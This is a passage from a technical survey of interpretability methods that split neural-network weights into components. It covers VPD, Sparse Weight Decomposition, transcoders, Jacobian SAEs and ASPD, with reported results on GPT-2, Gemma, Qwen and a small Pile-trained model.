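w_i = Σ_c u_c,i v_c

The vectors v_c therefore form a dictionary for the layer's read vectors, and the numbers u_c,i are the coefficients. The dictionary is learned from weights, but with a different training objective from an SAE's.

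A matrix can be split into more components than it has rows or columns. The toy network needs this because its W_in has 50 rows but helps compute 100 functions. But infinitely many sets of components add up to the same matrix. One of these sets has one component per neuron, which reproduces the weights perfectly but explains nothing, like an SAE dictionary that copies the neurons. A method therefore needs a criterion other than reproducing the matrix to choose among them.

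### From gradients to random ablation

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed three criteria for splitting a network's weights into components. The components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and spans few layers. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, makes each component a full set of weights for the network. For every input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output, then runs the network with only the k most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

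This worked on toy networks but was hard to scale. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, researchers have to choose k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

The stochastic version, from June 2025, uses rank-one components of single matrices. It learns to predict which components the network doesn't need, instead of relying on gradients, and tests the predictions by shrinking those components by random amounts. Bushnaq and colleagues tried it on a toy network from Elhage and colleagues that stores five concepts in two dimensions. Of the 20 components they allowed, five matched the five columns of the weight matrix almost exactly, and the other 15 shrank to nearly nothing. The attribution-based method had found the same five directions but made them about 10% too short.

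In the network with 50 neurons, the stochastic method split W_in into 100 components, one for each function. It found that the matrix of write vectors was a single block that the network uses as a whole, whereas the older method had split that matrix into 100 components too. Bushnaq and colleagues blame a badly chosen k for the earlier result. They say they hadn't known beforehand which answer was right, so even in a toy network it can be hard to tell whether a decomposition is correct.

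### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a complete language model. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the components leave over. Including Δ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps it small.

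A second network, the selector, predicts a number g_c between 0 and 1 for every component at every token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the component there. A value of 0 means that the model's output should stay the same if the component is weakened or removed. Each component is then multiplied by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with g_c = 1 always keeps its full strength, one with g_c = 0 can have any strength, and one with g_c = 0.4 can have any strength from 0.4 to 1. The leftover Δ always counts as unneeded. Training pushes the model with masked weights to give nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original, whatever the values of r_c.

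The selector could achieve this by marking every component as needed, since all the masks would then equal 1. To prevent that, the loss includes the sum of g_c^p over all components and positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the needed components.

Another penalty discourages components that do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some components did one job when their dot product with the input was positive and another when it was negative, much like neuron 9005 in Gemma. Splitting such a component in two doesn't reduce the number of components needed at each position, because one half or the other is needed wherever the whole was. The extra penalty therefore multiplies n, the number of positions in a batch where a component is needed, by log₂(1 + n). A component needed at 500 positions adds 500 × log₂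 501, or about 4,480, to the penalty. Two components needed at 250 positions each add about 3,990 in total, so training favours the split.

### Why every combination has to work

The masks matter because removing all the unneeded components at once is too weak a test. Suppose the weight matrix is the 2 × 2 identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and the inputs are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). The obvious decomposition is aaᵀ + bbᵀ, which needs one component for input a, one for b and both for c.

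A worse decomposition adds a component for c and another that cancels it, giving aaᵀ, bbᵀ, ccᵀ and −ccᵀ. These four still sum to the identity. On input c, the component ccᵀ produces the right output by itself, because c has length 1. It therefore looks as if every input now needs only one component.

| Components left on | Output for input c | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| ccᵀ only | (0.6, 0.8) | Yes |
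| All four | (0.6, 0.8) | Yes |
| ccᵀ and aaᵀ | (1.2, 0.8) | No |
| ccᵀ, aaᵀ and bbᵀ | (1.2, 1.6) | No |
| ccᵀ and −ccᵀ | (0, 0) | No |

A test that removes all the components marked as unneeded at once checks only the first row. If every combination has to work, the selector has to mark all four components as needed on input c, and the obvious decomposition is better because it needs only two. The stricter test keeps the method from creating a new component for each input, which at the extreme would amount to a lookup table of the training text.

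Random masks try only some of the combinations and tend to miss the worst ones. Suppose 100 unneeded components each change a token's score by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Random masks typically change the total by about 0.3. Keeping only the 50 that raise the score raises it by 5, which multiplies the token's odds by nearly 150. VPD trains on both random masks and adversarial ones, which gradient ascent adjusts to make the model's output as wrong as possible. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial masks, they could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random.

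The choice of test also changes conclusions about particular predictions. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of five attention components from the original model reduces this to 0.015, so they matter. But when the researchers ran the model with only the selected components and removed the same five, the probability stayed at about 1. A forum post with the same title as the paper argues that results like this cast some doubt on earlier work that identified the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

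Testing against every combination can also be too strict. Superposition produces many small, harmless interference effects, and an unlimited search could find a combination in which they all add up, as in the example with 100 components. For evaluation, the researchers therefore make the search use the same masks on every text in a batch. This favours masks that reveal a systematic fault over masks that only work because of a coincidence in one text. The researchers say they don't know how robust a decomposition should be.

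### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters they had trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embeddings. They allowed 38,912 components, and 9,972 ended up in use. On average, the selector marked 205 components as needed at each token position.

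The table shows the model's prediction loss with different components switched on. The last column shows what fraction of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss. All rows except the first leave out Δ.

| Components | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded components at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
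| Only components with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The row for g above 0 is the most relevant to explanation, because it uses only the roughly 205 components that the selector picks. With these alone, the model predicts about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. This is close to the tenth that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4. However, they replaced the activations at only one place in the model, whereas VPD replaces every layer. The comparison is also rough because the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

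The decomposition does much less well against adversarial masks. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded components can change the output completely. VPD's main advantage over weaker tests is supposed to be that unneeded components can be removed in any combination, but in this model that holds only against a short search.

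#### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also write to later layers. The researchers replaced all four MLP layers with VPD components or with transcoders of either type. VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did, both for the same number of active units and for the same number of active parameters.

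But this comparison unfairly favored VPD, because VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final output, some with the original model's activations as input and others with activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much the loss increased for the ordinary, single-layer transcoders.

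| Method | Tested on the same kind of input as in training | Tested on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer has the lowest loss, but it's the only method that works in both tests. The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original layers don't do. Some of VPD's stability probably comes from its training, which masks random subsets of the matrices at each step. Transcoders trained on a mixture of both kinds of input might also be more stable.

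#### Interpretability

The researchers measured interpretability with an odd-one-out test like the one for SPINE, but with a language model as the judge and with texts on which the model being studied did or didn't need a component. VPD components did about as well as transcoders trained on activations and better than transcoders trained on the final output, but only when the researchers ignored all cases where g was below 0.1. This seems reasonable, because removing those cases raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

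Many of the clearest examples are in the attention layers, where one component responds to forms of "to be" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". These layers also provide the best evidence in a real language model that a mechanism can spread over several of the model's built-in units. In one layer, several of the six attention heads attend to recent tokens, and much of this behaviour comes from one pair of components that spans them. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed the attention to recent tokens in all of these heads. This supports the argument against explaining a model one unit at a time, but the evidence covers only attention heads, not MLP neurons.

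A label can describe when a component is active without describing what it does. Cao and colleagues test for this by pairing each component with the SAE feature it affects most and checking whether the two activate on similar text.

#### Feature splitting and stability

Larger SAEs and transcoders often replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, called feature splitting. VPD should avoid this, because the special component for input c in the earlier example is a split of the same kind. The researchers varied the number of allowed components from half to four times the standard number. Each time, 6,500 to 7,000 components were active at least once per million tokens. The number of active transcoder features, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

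The researchers also looked for direct signs of splitting by comparing output directions in small and large versions of each method. In the ordinary transcoders, 57% of the small version's features had more than one match (cosine above 0.5) in the large version, compared with 2.7% for VPD. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD components from different runs often have no close match at all.

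The researchers measured this by repeating VPD with different random starts and matching each component to the closest one in another run. The table gives the average cosine similarity between matched components.

| Method | Average cosine of closest match |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions (u) | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole components (uvᵀ) | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
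| Transcoders trained on activations | 0.81 |

VPD therefore finds a similar number of components in each run, but the components themselves differ. Untrained write and read directions score about 0.13, so the matches aren't due to chance, but they are far too loose to show that VPD has found the one correct way to split the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, each could still help predict the effect of an edit, but a statement like "this neuron's weights consist of these five parts" would be true only for a particular run.

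#### Editing the weights by hand

Because a component has one read direction and one write direction, changing what it writes doesn't change when it's active. The researchers chose a component in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with a multiple of the unembedding direction for "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The multiple had to be negative because the dot product of the component's read direction with its input is negative on emoticons.

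The hand edit worked, but fine-tuning worked better when it had enough examples. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for the same matrix to produce the same change while leaving other predictions alone. With 947 training examples, the adapters had smaller side effects than the hand edit at the same probability of "o", both near emoticons and elsewhere. With ten examples, they had smaller side effects near emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. The researchers had used the component to find these training examples, so VPD also helped the adapters.

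Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because the model happened to have several components devoted to emoticons. The example still tests the explanation more directly than labeling the component would, since the researchers used what they knew about one part of the old weight matrix to predict the effect of a new matrix. Making the same edit to the most emoticon-specific neuron would show whether the component was a better unit than a neuron.

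### The same kind of function, but a learned selector

Bushnaq and colleagues' main argument for decomposing weights is that activation methods use a different kind of function from the network. A transcoder replaces a layer with a much wider one, often with a different nonlinearity, that can compute things the original layer can't. Researchers therefore have to guess the form of the original computation, and if they guess wrong, the transcoder may produce the right outputs in a different way. In VPD, by contrast, every combination of components is a possible set of weights for the original architecture. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post from Goodfire, where much of this research took place, compares studying only activations to studying a program's variables while it runs without reading its source code.

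The transcoders' failures on unfamiliar inputs support this argument. The argument also explains why a VPD component is easier to edit, since any change to it also changes the model's weight matrix.

However, Yan and colleagues note that VPD needs text as well as the model's weights to train both its components and its selector. The selector is itself an eight-layer transformer that takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices. Unlike the model, it can also attend to later tokens. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model. VPD's training used about 13 billion tokens of text, compared with 500 million for each transcoder.

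The choice of text therefore affects VPD as it affects an SAE. If the text contained no Korean, the weights that respond to Korean would still be somewhere in the sum, because the sum is exact. But nothing in training would push them into a component of their own.

The selector could also perform some of the computation that the explanation attributes to the components. Bushnaq and colleagues say that if training used the values of g directly as masks, almost perfect reconstruction would be trivial to get, without capturing more of the model's real computation. The random and adversarial masks are meant to prevent this, but the adversarial results show that they only partly succeed. Each component has the same form as the original weights, but the rule for when it applies comes from a large network that nobody has explained.

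Neurons also remain part of the explanation, because each neuron applies the nonlinearity to the sum of what the components of W_in contribute to it. The effect of removing one component therefore depends on the others, as it does for neurons that feed the same SAE feature. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on these interactions.

VPD has another drawback for explaining a single neuron. It limits how many components the model needs on each input, but not how many contribute to each neuron's weights. A component can contribute to thousands of neurons, so one neuron's read vector could be a sum of hundreds of terms.

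### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Sparse Weight Decomposition, which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, limits the number of connections instead. It approximates a weight matrix as

W ≈ AB

where most of the entries in both A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one unit, which reads from some of the input coordinates and writes to some of the output coordinates. The units are the same for every input, so the method needs no selector. An algorithm from model compression fits A and B in turn, usually with a small sample of activations to determine which errors matter.

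Yan and colleagues first replaced the matrix of write vectors in layer 8 of GPT-2 with two factors that had half as many non-zero entries. The factors came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens of text, while transcoders and a modified version of VPD needed about a million. The researchers modified VPD because the original version never became accurate enough on a single matrix for a fair comparison.

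They then looked for the smallest sets of units that could carry out four simple tasks, such as comparing numbers or choosing the right pronoun. They ranked the units by estimated effect on the task, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activations. At the same level of performance, their method needed fewer connections than transcoders or the modified VPD. They got the same result on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model than those in most work on neuron weights.

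Counting connections favours a method designed to have few of them. In this GPT-2 matrix, a dense rank-one unit has 3,840 connections, one to each of the 3,072 neurons and 768 residual stream coordinates. Yan and colleagues also tested two exact factorisations and found that they needed more connections, but both have dense factors, which puts them at a disadvantage on this measure. They also report that the sparse factors usually needed fewer units, which is stronger evidence. It would have been useful to test the neuron list as well, since it is also an exact factorisation, requires no data, and has only 769 connections per unit.

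The factors are also not a very short description of the weights. At 50% sparsity, they take about as much space to store as the original matrix, counting the positions of their non-zero entries.

Errors accumulate when the method replaces many matrices at once. After the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, the loss was 3.90. They reduced it to 3.44 by fine-tuning the non-zero entries. A model trained from scratch with sparse weights had about the same loss, 3.45, but the fine-tuning used less than 1% as much text. However, fine-tuning adjusts the entries to predict text rather than to reproduce GPT-2's matrices, so the result explains the original weights less directly.

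It's also unclear whether sparse connections make a unit meaningful. Sparsity is easy to interpret on the neuron side of the matrix, because each unit combines a limited group of neurons. On the other side, sparsity limits the unit to some coordinates of the residual stream, and a single coordinate usually has no meaning. A concept stored in superposition is a direction that may involve most of the coordinates, so a sparse unit can't write exactly in that direction. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units aren't unique and can depend on the sparsity level, the sample of text and the starting point.

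So far, there is little evidence that people can interpret the units. The researchers examined six high-ranking units from the number-comparison task by looking at the text that activated each one most strongly. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. They searched only 2,048 tokens of text, so a unit's twenty strongest examples were roughly the top 1% of the sample.

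## Learning weight components and activation features together

A weight matrix has infinitely many decompositions, and the one that best describes the model depends on the inputs. In the layer with two neurons whose read vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1), suppose every input lies along (1, 0) or (0, 1). Two components that each read one coordinate then give the shorter description, because each input needs only one component but activates both neurons. If every input instead lies along (1, 3) or (1, −3), listing the neurons is shorter. The first neuron responds to (1, 3) with 6 and to (1, −3) with 0, and the second does the reverse, while every input needs both components. The weights are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to choose between the two descriptions.

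VPD chooses components by testing which ones the model's final output depends on. Cao and colleagues argue that activations are a better guide, because they show what information is present when a weight is in use. Their method learns activation features and weight components together. Two earlier methods had already moved sparse dictionaries from describing activations towards describing computation.

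### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two matrices as an SAE, but its target is an MLP layer's output instead of its own input x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each feature is in effect a plain neuron, with a row of W_enc as its read vector and a column of W_dec as its write vector. The transcoder is therefore a much wider MLP in which few neurons fire at once.

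With one SAE before an MLP and another after it, the original neurons still lie between the two sets of features, and the strength of each connection changes with the input. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so the connection from one layer's feature to a later one is a fixed dot product. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports that in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders disturbed the model's predictions no more than SAEs with equally many active features, and often less. In a blind comparison, the researchers rated 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features as interpretable. They had tuned the learning rate on transcoders only, so the results support calling transcoders competitive with SAEs, but not better.

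In a blind test, the same researchers tried to work out what a GPT-2 feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. They traced its strongest inputs on a hidden passage back to features in the first layer, then used the token embeddings to see which tokens activate those features. This pointed to a semicolon preceded by an opening bracket, a surname and a year. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations, and reading the text confirmed this. This was the main example of nine.

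They also compared transcoder features with neurons on prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model has to continue with a later year. When they kept only a few units of one MLP layer, transcoder features did better than the same number of neurons, up to about 24. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer.

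In an ordinary model, we can't check whether a transcoder finds the units a layer really uses, because nobody knows what those units are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small model in which they are known. It has five layers and was trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can fire on any token. These neurons are fairly easy to interpret. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could pick out the text that activates it 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

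The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these layers, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time. For each neuron's write vector, they found the closest decoder direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, compared with about 0.23 expected for random directions. The SAE did worse even though its main assumption was exactly true, since every output was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list.

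The transcoder has an advantage in this test because it has almost the same form as the layer it imitates. It still performed better when Korznikov and colleagues varied the number of active features and the rule for selecting them, but these changes still left one wide sparse layer imitating another. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) recommends that researchers stop training SAEs on MLP outputs. It favours skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the input to the output.

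### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the original MLP and change the dictionaries around it. They train one SAE on the layer's input x and another on its output y, and penalise connections between the two. The connections are the entries of a Jacobian matrix J, where J_ij is the change in output feature i per small change in input feature j:

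L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij|

With 32,000 features on each side, J has about a billion entries for every token. But each SAE keeps only k = 32 features active, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries can be nonzero, which makes the penalty practical to compute. Training a pair of SAEs on the smallest Pythia model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE.

The penalty removed most of the large entries, while reconstruction became only slightly worse and the features stayed about as interpretable. Farnik and colleagues also repeated the comparison with untrained networks, a control that ordinary SAEs had failed. The Jacobians were sparser in the trained network than in one with random weights, and the penalty had a larger effect on the trained network. Sparse connections therefore seem to reflect something learned in training, at least more than sparse activations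 do.

A Jacobian describes the effects of small changes in a feature, so it could miss the effects of large ones. Farnik and colleagues varied one input feature at a time and found that 88% of the resulting curves were straight lines. Another 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight after it. When they lowered an input feature by 1 (a typical strength is 2.5), the Jacobian correctly predicted the size of the change for 97.7% of pairs. But these tests held all other features fixed, so a line's slope could still differ between texts.

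The formula for J shows why, and it also connects the method to individual neurons. For the plain MLPs in Pythia, if both features are active,

J_ij = Σ_n (e_i · w_out,n) f′(z_n) (w_in,n · d_j)

The sum runs over the neurons n. The first factor is the output feature's response to the neuron's output, and the last is the input feature's effect on the neuron. Both depend only on fixed weights. The middle factor, f′(z_n), is the slope of the neuron's nonlinearity at its current input z_n, which depends on the text.

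Suppose the input feature's effect is 0.5 on one neuron and 0.6 on another, the output feature's responses to them are 0.4 and −0.3, and both slopes are 1. The Jacobian entry is 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02, which looks like no connection, even though both neurons connect the two features. On a text where the second neuron is off, its slope is 0 and the entry becomes 0.20. A sparse Jacobian is therefore weak evidence that single neurons have simple weights, because much of the sparsity could come from neurons cancelling each other.

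The method handles one MLP layer at a time, and Farnik and colleagues have not yet extended it to gated neurons. It also does not split the weight matrices into components.

### One code for features and components

Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which Cao and colleagues published in September 2026, does split the matrices. For a weight matrix W with input x, it approximates the output Wx as

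ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

As in VPD, v_c determines what component c reads and u_c what it writes. The switch g_c is either 0 or 1.

VPD needs a large separate network to set the switches, but ASPD takes them from an SAE. An encoder receives the residual stream r at the same token, and a BatchTopK rule leaves about 32 non-zero feature strengths s_c. A decoder rebuilds r from these strengths, as in any SAE. The same strengths also control the components, since component c is on wherever s_c is above zero. Training minimises both errors at once:

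L = ‖Wx − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²

Ideally, Cao and colleagues would require each component to have causal links with only a few features. In the larger models, they used 36,864 components and as many features, so this would mean testing about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. The shared code replaces those tests with a fixed pairing, so that feature 500 and component 500, for example, always fire together.

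This pairing determines when a component is active, but not what its read direction responds to. For example, a feature for Korean text could activate a component whose read direction responds mainly to punctuation. Labeling that component "Korean" would correctly describe where it acts, but would be a poor description of what it does there.

A transcoder is a special case of this scheme with no second error (λ = 0), x instead of r as the encoder's input, and v_c as the encoder direction. Component c is then on when v_c · x is positive, so g_c (v_c · x) equals ReLU(v_c · x), and the formula for ŷ is that of a transcoder without biases. This equivalence holds only for a transcoder trained to imitate a single matrix. An ordinary transcoder imitates a whole MLP, including its nonlinearity, so its features aren't parts of any one matrix.

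### Components that need not add up

ASPD's training doesn't force the components to add up to W. In the earlier example, W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the inputs are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). VPD's masks rule out a special component for c. ASPD, however, can have one feature and one component for each input (aaᵀ, bbᵀ and ccᵀ), use a single component every time, and reduce both errors to zero, even though the three components sum to a matrix that doubles c.

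ASPD therefore splits the matrix's behaviour on the training text. VPD's exact sum keeps even the weights that respond to text missing from the training sample, such as Korean, whereas ASPD could omit those weights altogether.

Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's penalty on the difference between W and the sum of the components, but only to the transcoder version and to VPD itself. On the Qwen matrix, the penalty cut the transcoder version's interpretability score from 0.60 to 0.36. A version of VPD's random masks lowered the score even more. They accept that such masks prevent special-purpose components by design, and leave adding the masks to ASPD for later work.

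### Tests on three pretrained models

The comparison covers one matrix in each of three models: the read matrix of the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small, the write matrix of a middle MLP layer in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. Every method trained on 2 billion tokens and targeted 32 active components per token. Cao and colleagues also tested VPD with ASPD's first error added to its loss, which they call the internal loss.

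The intruder test is the odd-one-out test already used on VPD, and random guessing would score 0.2. The matching test pairs each component with the feature it affects most in a separate SAE, which the researchers trained on the matrix's output. A language model then rates from 1 to 3 how similar the texts that activate the component are to those that activate the feature. The score is the average rating minus the average for random pairs.

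| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Intruder, transcoder version | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Intruder, VPD with internal loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Matching, ASPD | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Matching, transcoder version | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Matching, VPD | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
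| Matching, VPD with internal loss | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

ASPD clearly beats VPD in every intruder test comparison. It also beats the transcoder version on GPT-2 and, by a wide margin, on Gemma, while the two are level on Qwen. In the matching test, the two are level on all three models, given intervals of ±0.11 to ±0.17.

The transcoder version differs from ASPD in three ways, so the Gemma result doesn't show that learning features and components together explains the gap between them. One difference is that the transcoder version's switches depend on the matrix's own input, which for a write matrix is the neurons' activations. Cao and colleagues suspect that this input carries too little information, and report that most of the resulting components fire on very few, unrelated tokens. Testing a transcoder version whose switches depend on the residual stream would show how much of the gap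 remains without this difference.

For attention output matrices, ASPD's encoder reads the residual stream after the attention layer has written to it. On Qwen, the switches therefore depend partly on the output they are supposed to help explain.

The matching test also has a weakness, because it counts a component's effect on a feature only on tokens where the feature is active. This favours pairing components with features that fire at the same time. Such pairs will have similar activating texts whether or not one causes the other, so pairing by co-occurrence alone would have been a better baseline than pairing at random.

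#### Was VPD a fair baseline?

Cao and colleagues trained the VPD baseline themselves on a single matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had split all 24 matrices of a small model together. They also used the same loss weights for the plain version in all three models. On Gemma, the tokens that activate two VPD components overlap by 44% on average, compared with 3% for ASPD. This high overlap looks more like the result of a failed training run than a limit of VPD.

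The researchers tested changes that could help VPD. Ignoring all cases where g was below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, raised its intruder score on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53, level with the transcoder version. With the same change, VPD scored only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. Automatically adjusting the sparsity penalty didn't fix VPD's poor results either.

Cao and colleagues attribute the failure to VPD learning from the model's final output, which is far from a middle matrix in a deep model. But the internal loss gives VPD a signal right at the matrix, and it raised the intruder scores on the larger models only to 0.25 and 0.24. Something else must account for most of the gap, and the experiments don't isolate it.

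#### Editing the matrix

In the third test, the researchers picked a feature of the separate SAE, found the components with the largest effect on it, and deleted them by subtracting them from W. They then measured the chosen feature's share of the total change across all features, and divided this by its share when they deleted an equal number of random components. The table gives this ratio, with the undivided share in brackets.

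| One target feature | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 (4.0%) | 2.7 (1.3%) | 6.7 (5.3%) |
| Transcoder version | 3.0 (4.9%) | 4.3 (1.2%) | 2.5 (5.0%) |
| VPD | 0.9 (1.7%) | 0.5 (0.4%) | 0.9 (2.0%) |

Deleting VPD's chosen components was no more precise than deleting random ones. The transcoder version has the best ratio on Gemma, and its lead grows when the edit targets several features at once (4.0 against 1.8). On Qwen, ASPD's ratio is far higher, almost entirely because random ASPD components do worse. The shares themselves are nearly equal, at 5.3% and 5.0%.

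Even with the best edits, at least 94% of the change landed on untargeted features. The measurement also covers only tokens where a target feature is active, so it leaves out side effects on other text. These could be serious, because a component normally acts only when its switch is on, but subtracting it from W removes it for every input. In the example with the identity matrix, subtracting ccᵀ correctly turns the output for c into zero, but it also changes the output for a from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48).

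None of the three tests measures how well the model predicts text when the components replace the matrix, and Cao and colleagues report no comparison between runs with different random starts. ASPD's switches come from an SAE with tens of thousands of features. Such features change from run to run, so ASPD's components may well change too.

### Following a computation through the weights

To trace whole computations, Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 6,144 components in each. They score the connection from component 1 to a later component 2 as

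E[g₂ g₁ (v₁ · x)] (u₁ · v₂)

The average measures how strongly component 1 acts where component 2 is on. The dot product measures how well the direction component 1 writes matches the direction component 2 reads.

They applied ASPD to a well-known case. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary", and earlier researchers had identified the attention heads responsible. ASPD breaks those heads into components. One component in layer 3 fires on repeated names, and one in layer 5 fires when an earlier sequence starts to repeat. Both feed into components of a layer-8 head that fire on names, and more strongly on second mentions. From the final "to", this head attends to the second "John" and passes on a signal that steers a later head towards "Mary".

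The best evidence is that removing one component from the layer-8 head's query matrix and one from its key matrix strongly reduced the head's attention to the second "John". The components for repetition also responded consistently with their labels when tested on sequences of random tokens.

The account is still coarse, since Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary". The most important component in the later head responds to women in general, promoting women's names and suppressing men's. That would help the model choose Mary over John, but not Mary over Anne. They also worked from a single prompt and a known map of the circuit, so their test is weaker than the blind study of the semicolon feature.

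The labels are also less independent than they look, because the query, key and value matrices of a layer share one set of switches. A key component and a value component with the same number always fire on the same tokens, so finding "names" in both counts as a single finding.

A second example passes through MLP neurons. In layer 7, a component of the read matrix fires on text about NBC, ABC and Fox and reads residual-stream features for news organisations. Its strongest connection is to a component of the write matrix that fires on news more broadly and writes towards features for news, papers and tabloids. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a step from particular organisations to a general topic. They support this interpretation with connection scores and labels but do not test it with an edit.

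The score for this connection also leaves out the neurons' nonlinearity. It multiplies what the first component adds to each of the 3,072 neurons by what the second component reads from that neuron, then sums the products, as if every neuron passed its input on unchanged. Multiplying each term by the neuron's slope, as in the formula of Farnik and colleagues, would correct for this on any given text. The separate terms would also show which neurons contribute to the connection.

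### From components back to neurons

An ASPD component isn't tied to any one neuron, but its vectors say how it relates to each of them. In a read matrix, u_c has one entry per neuron. On a given input, the total that neuron n receives is approximately

w_in,n · x ≈ Σ_c g_c u_c,n (v_c · x)

About 32 components are active, so the sum has about 32 labeled terms, which together give a short explanation of why the neuron fired on that token. Adding up u_c,n v_c over all the components would give a candidate explanation of the read vector itself, but ASPD doesn't make the components add up to W, so a researcher would have to check the result against the real weights.

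In a write matrix, v_c has one entry per neuron and u_c lies in the residual stream. The active components can match the neurons' total output while misstating what each neuron contributed. Suppose two neurons have the write vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both have an activation of 2. Their outputs are (2, 2) and (2, −2), which add up to (4, 0). One component with v = (1, 1) and u = (1, 0) produces this total alone, so a second component for the other coordinate can stay off. In the active component, each neuron contributes (2, 0).

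That is correct for the layer as a whole but wrong for both neurons, because each also wrote to the second coordinate and the two contributions cancelled. The explanation in effect gives a neuron a different write vector depending on which components are active, although its real write vector never changes.

Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model gives some idea of how many parts to expect in a neuron. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse ones, and measured which sparse neurons were active when each new neuron fired. The new neurons were polysemantic. One combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". On average, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a new neuron's association with the sparse layer.

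They then averaged the sparse neurons' weight vectors, weighting each by its association with the new neuron. This average had a cosine of about 0.60 with the new neuron's real weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled associations. The match is evidence that a polysemantic neuron's weights are a mixture of simpler ones, because activity fixed the proportions in advance. Freely chosen coefficients would have guaranteed a perfect match. But a cosine of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the weights, even though the right parts were known beforehand in this model.

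## Explaining neurons and single weights without a learned dictionary

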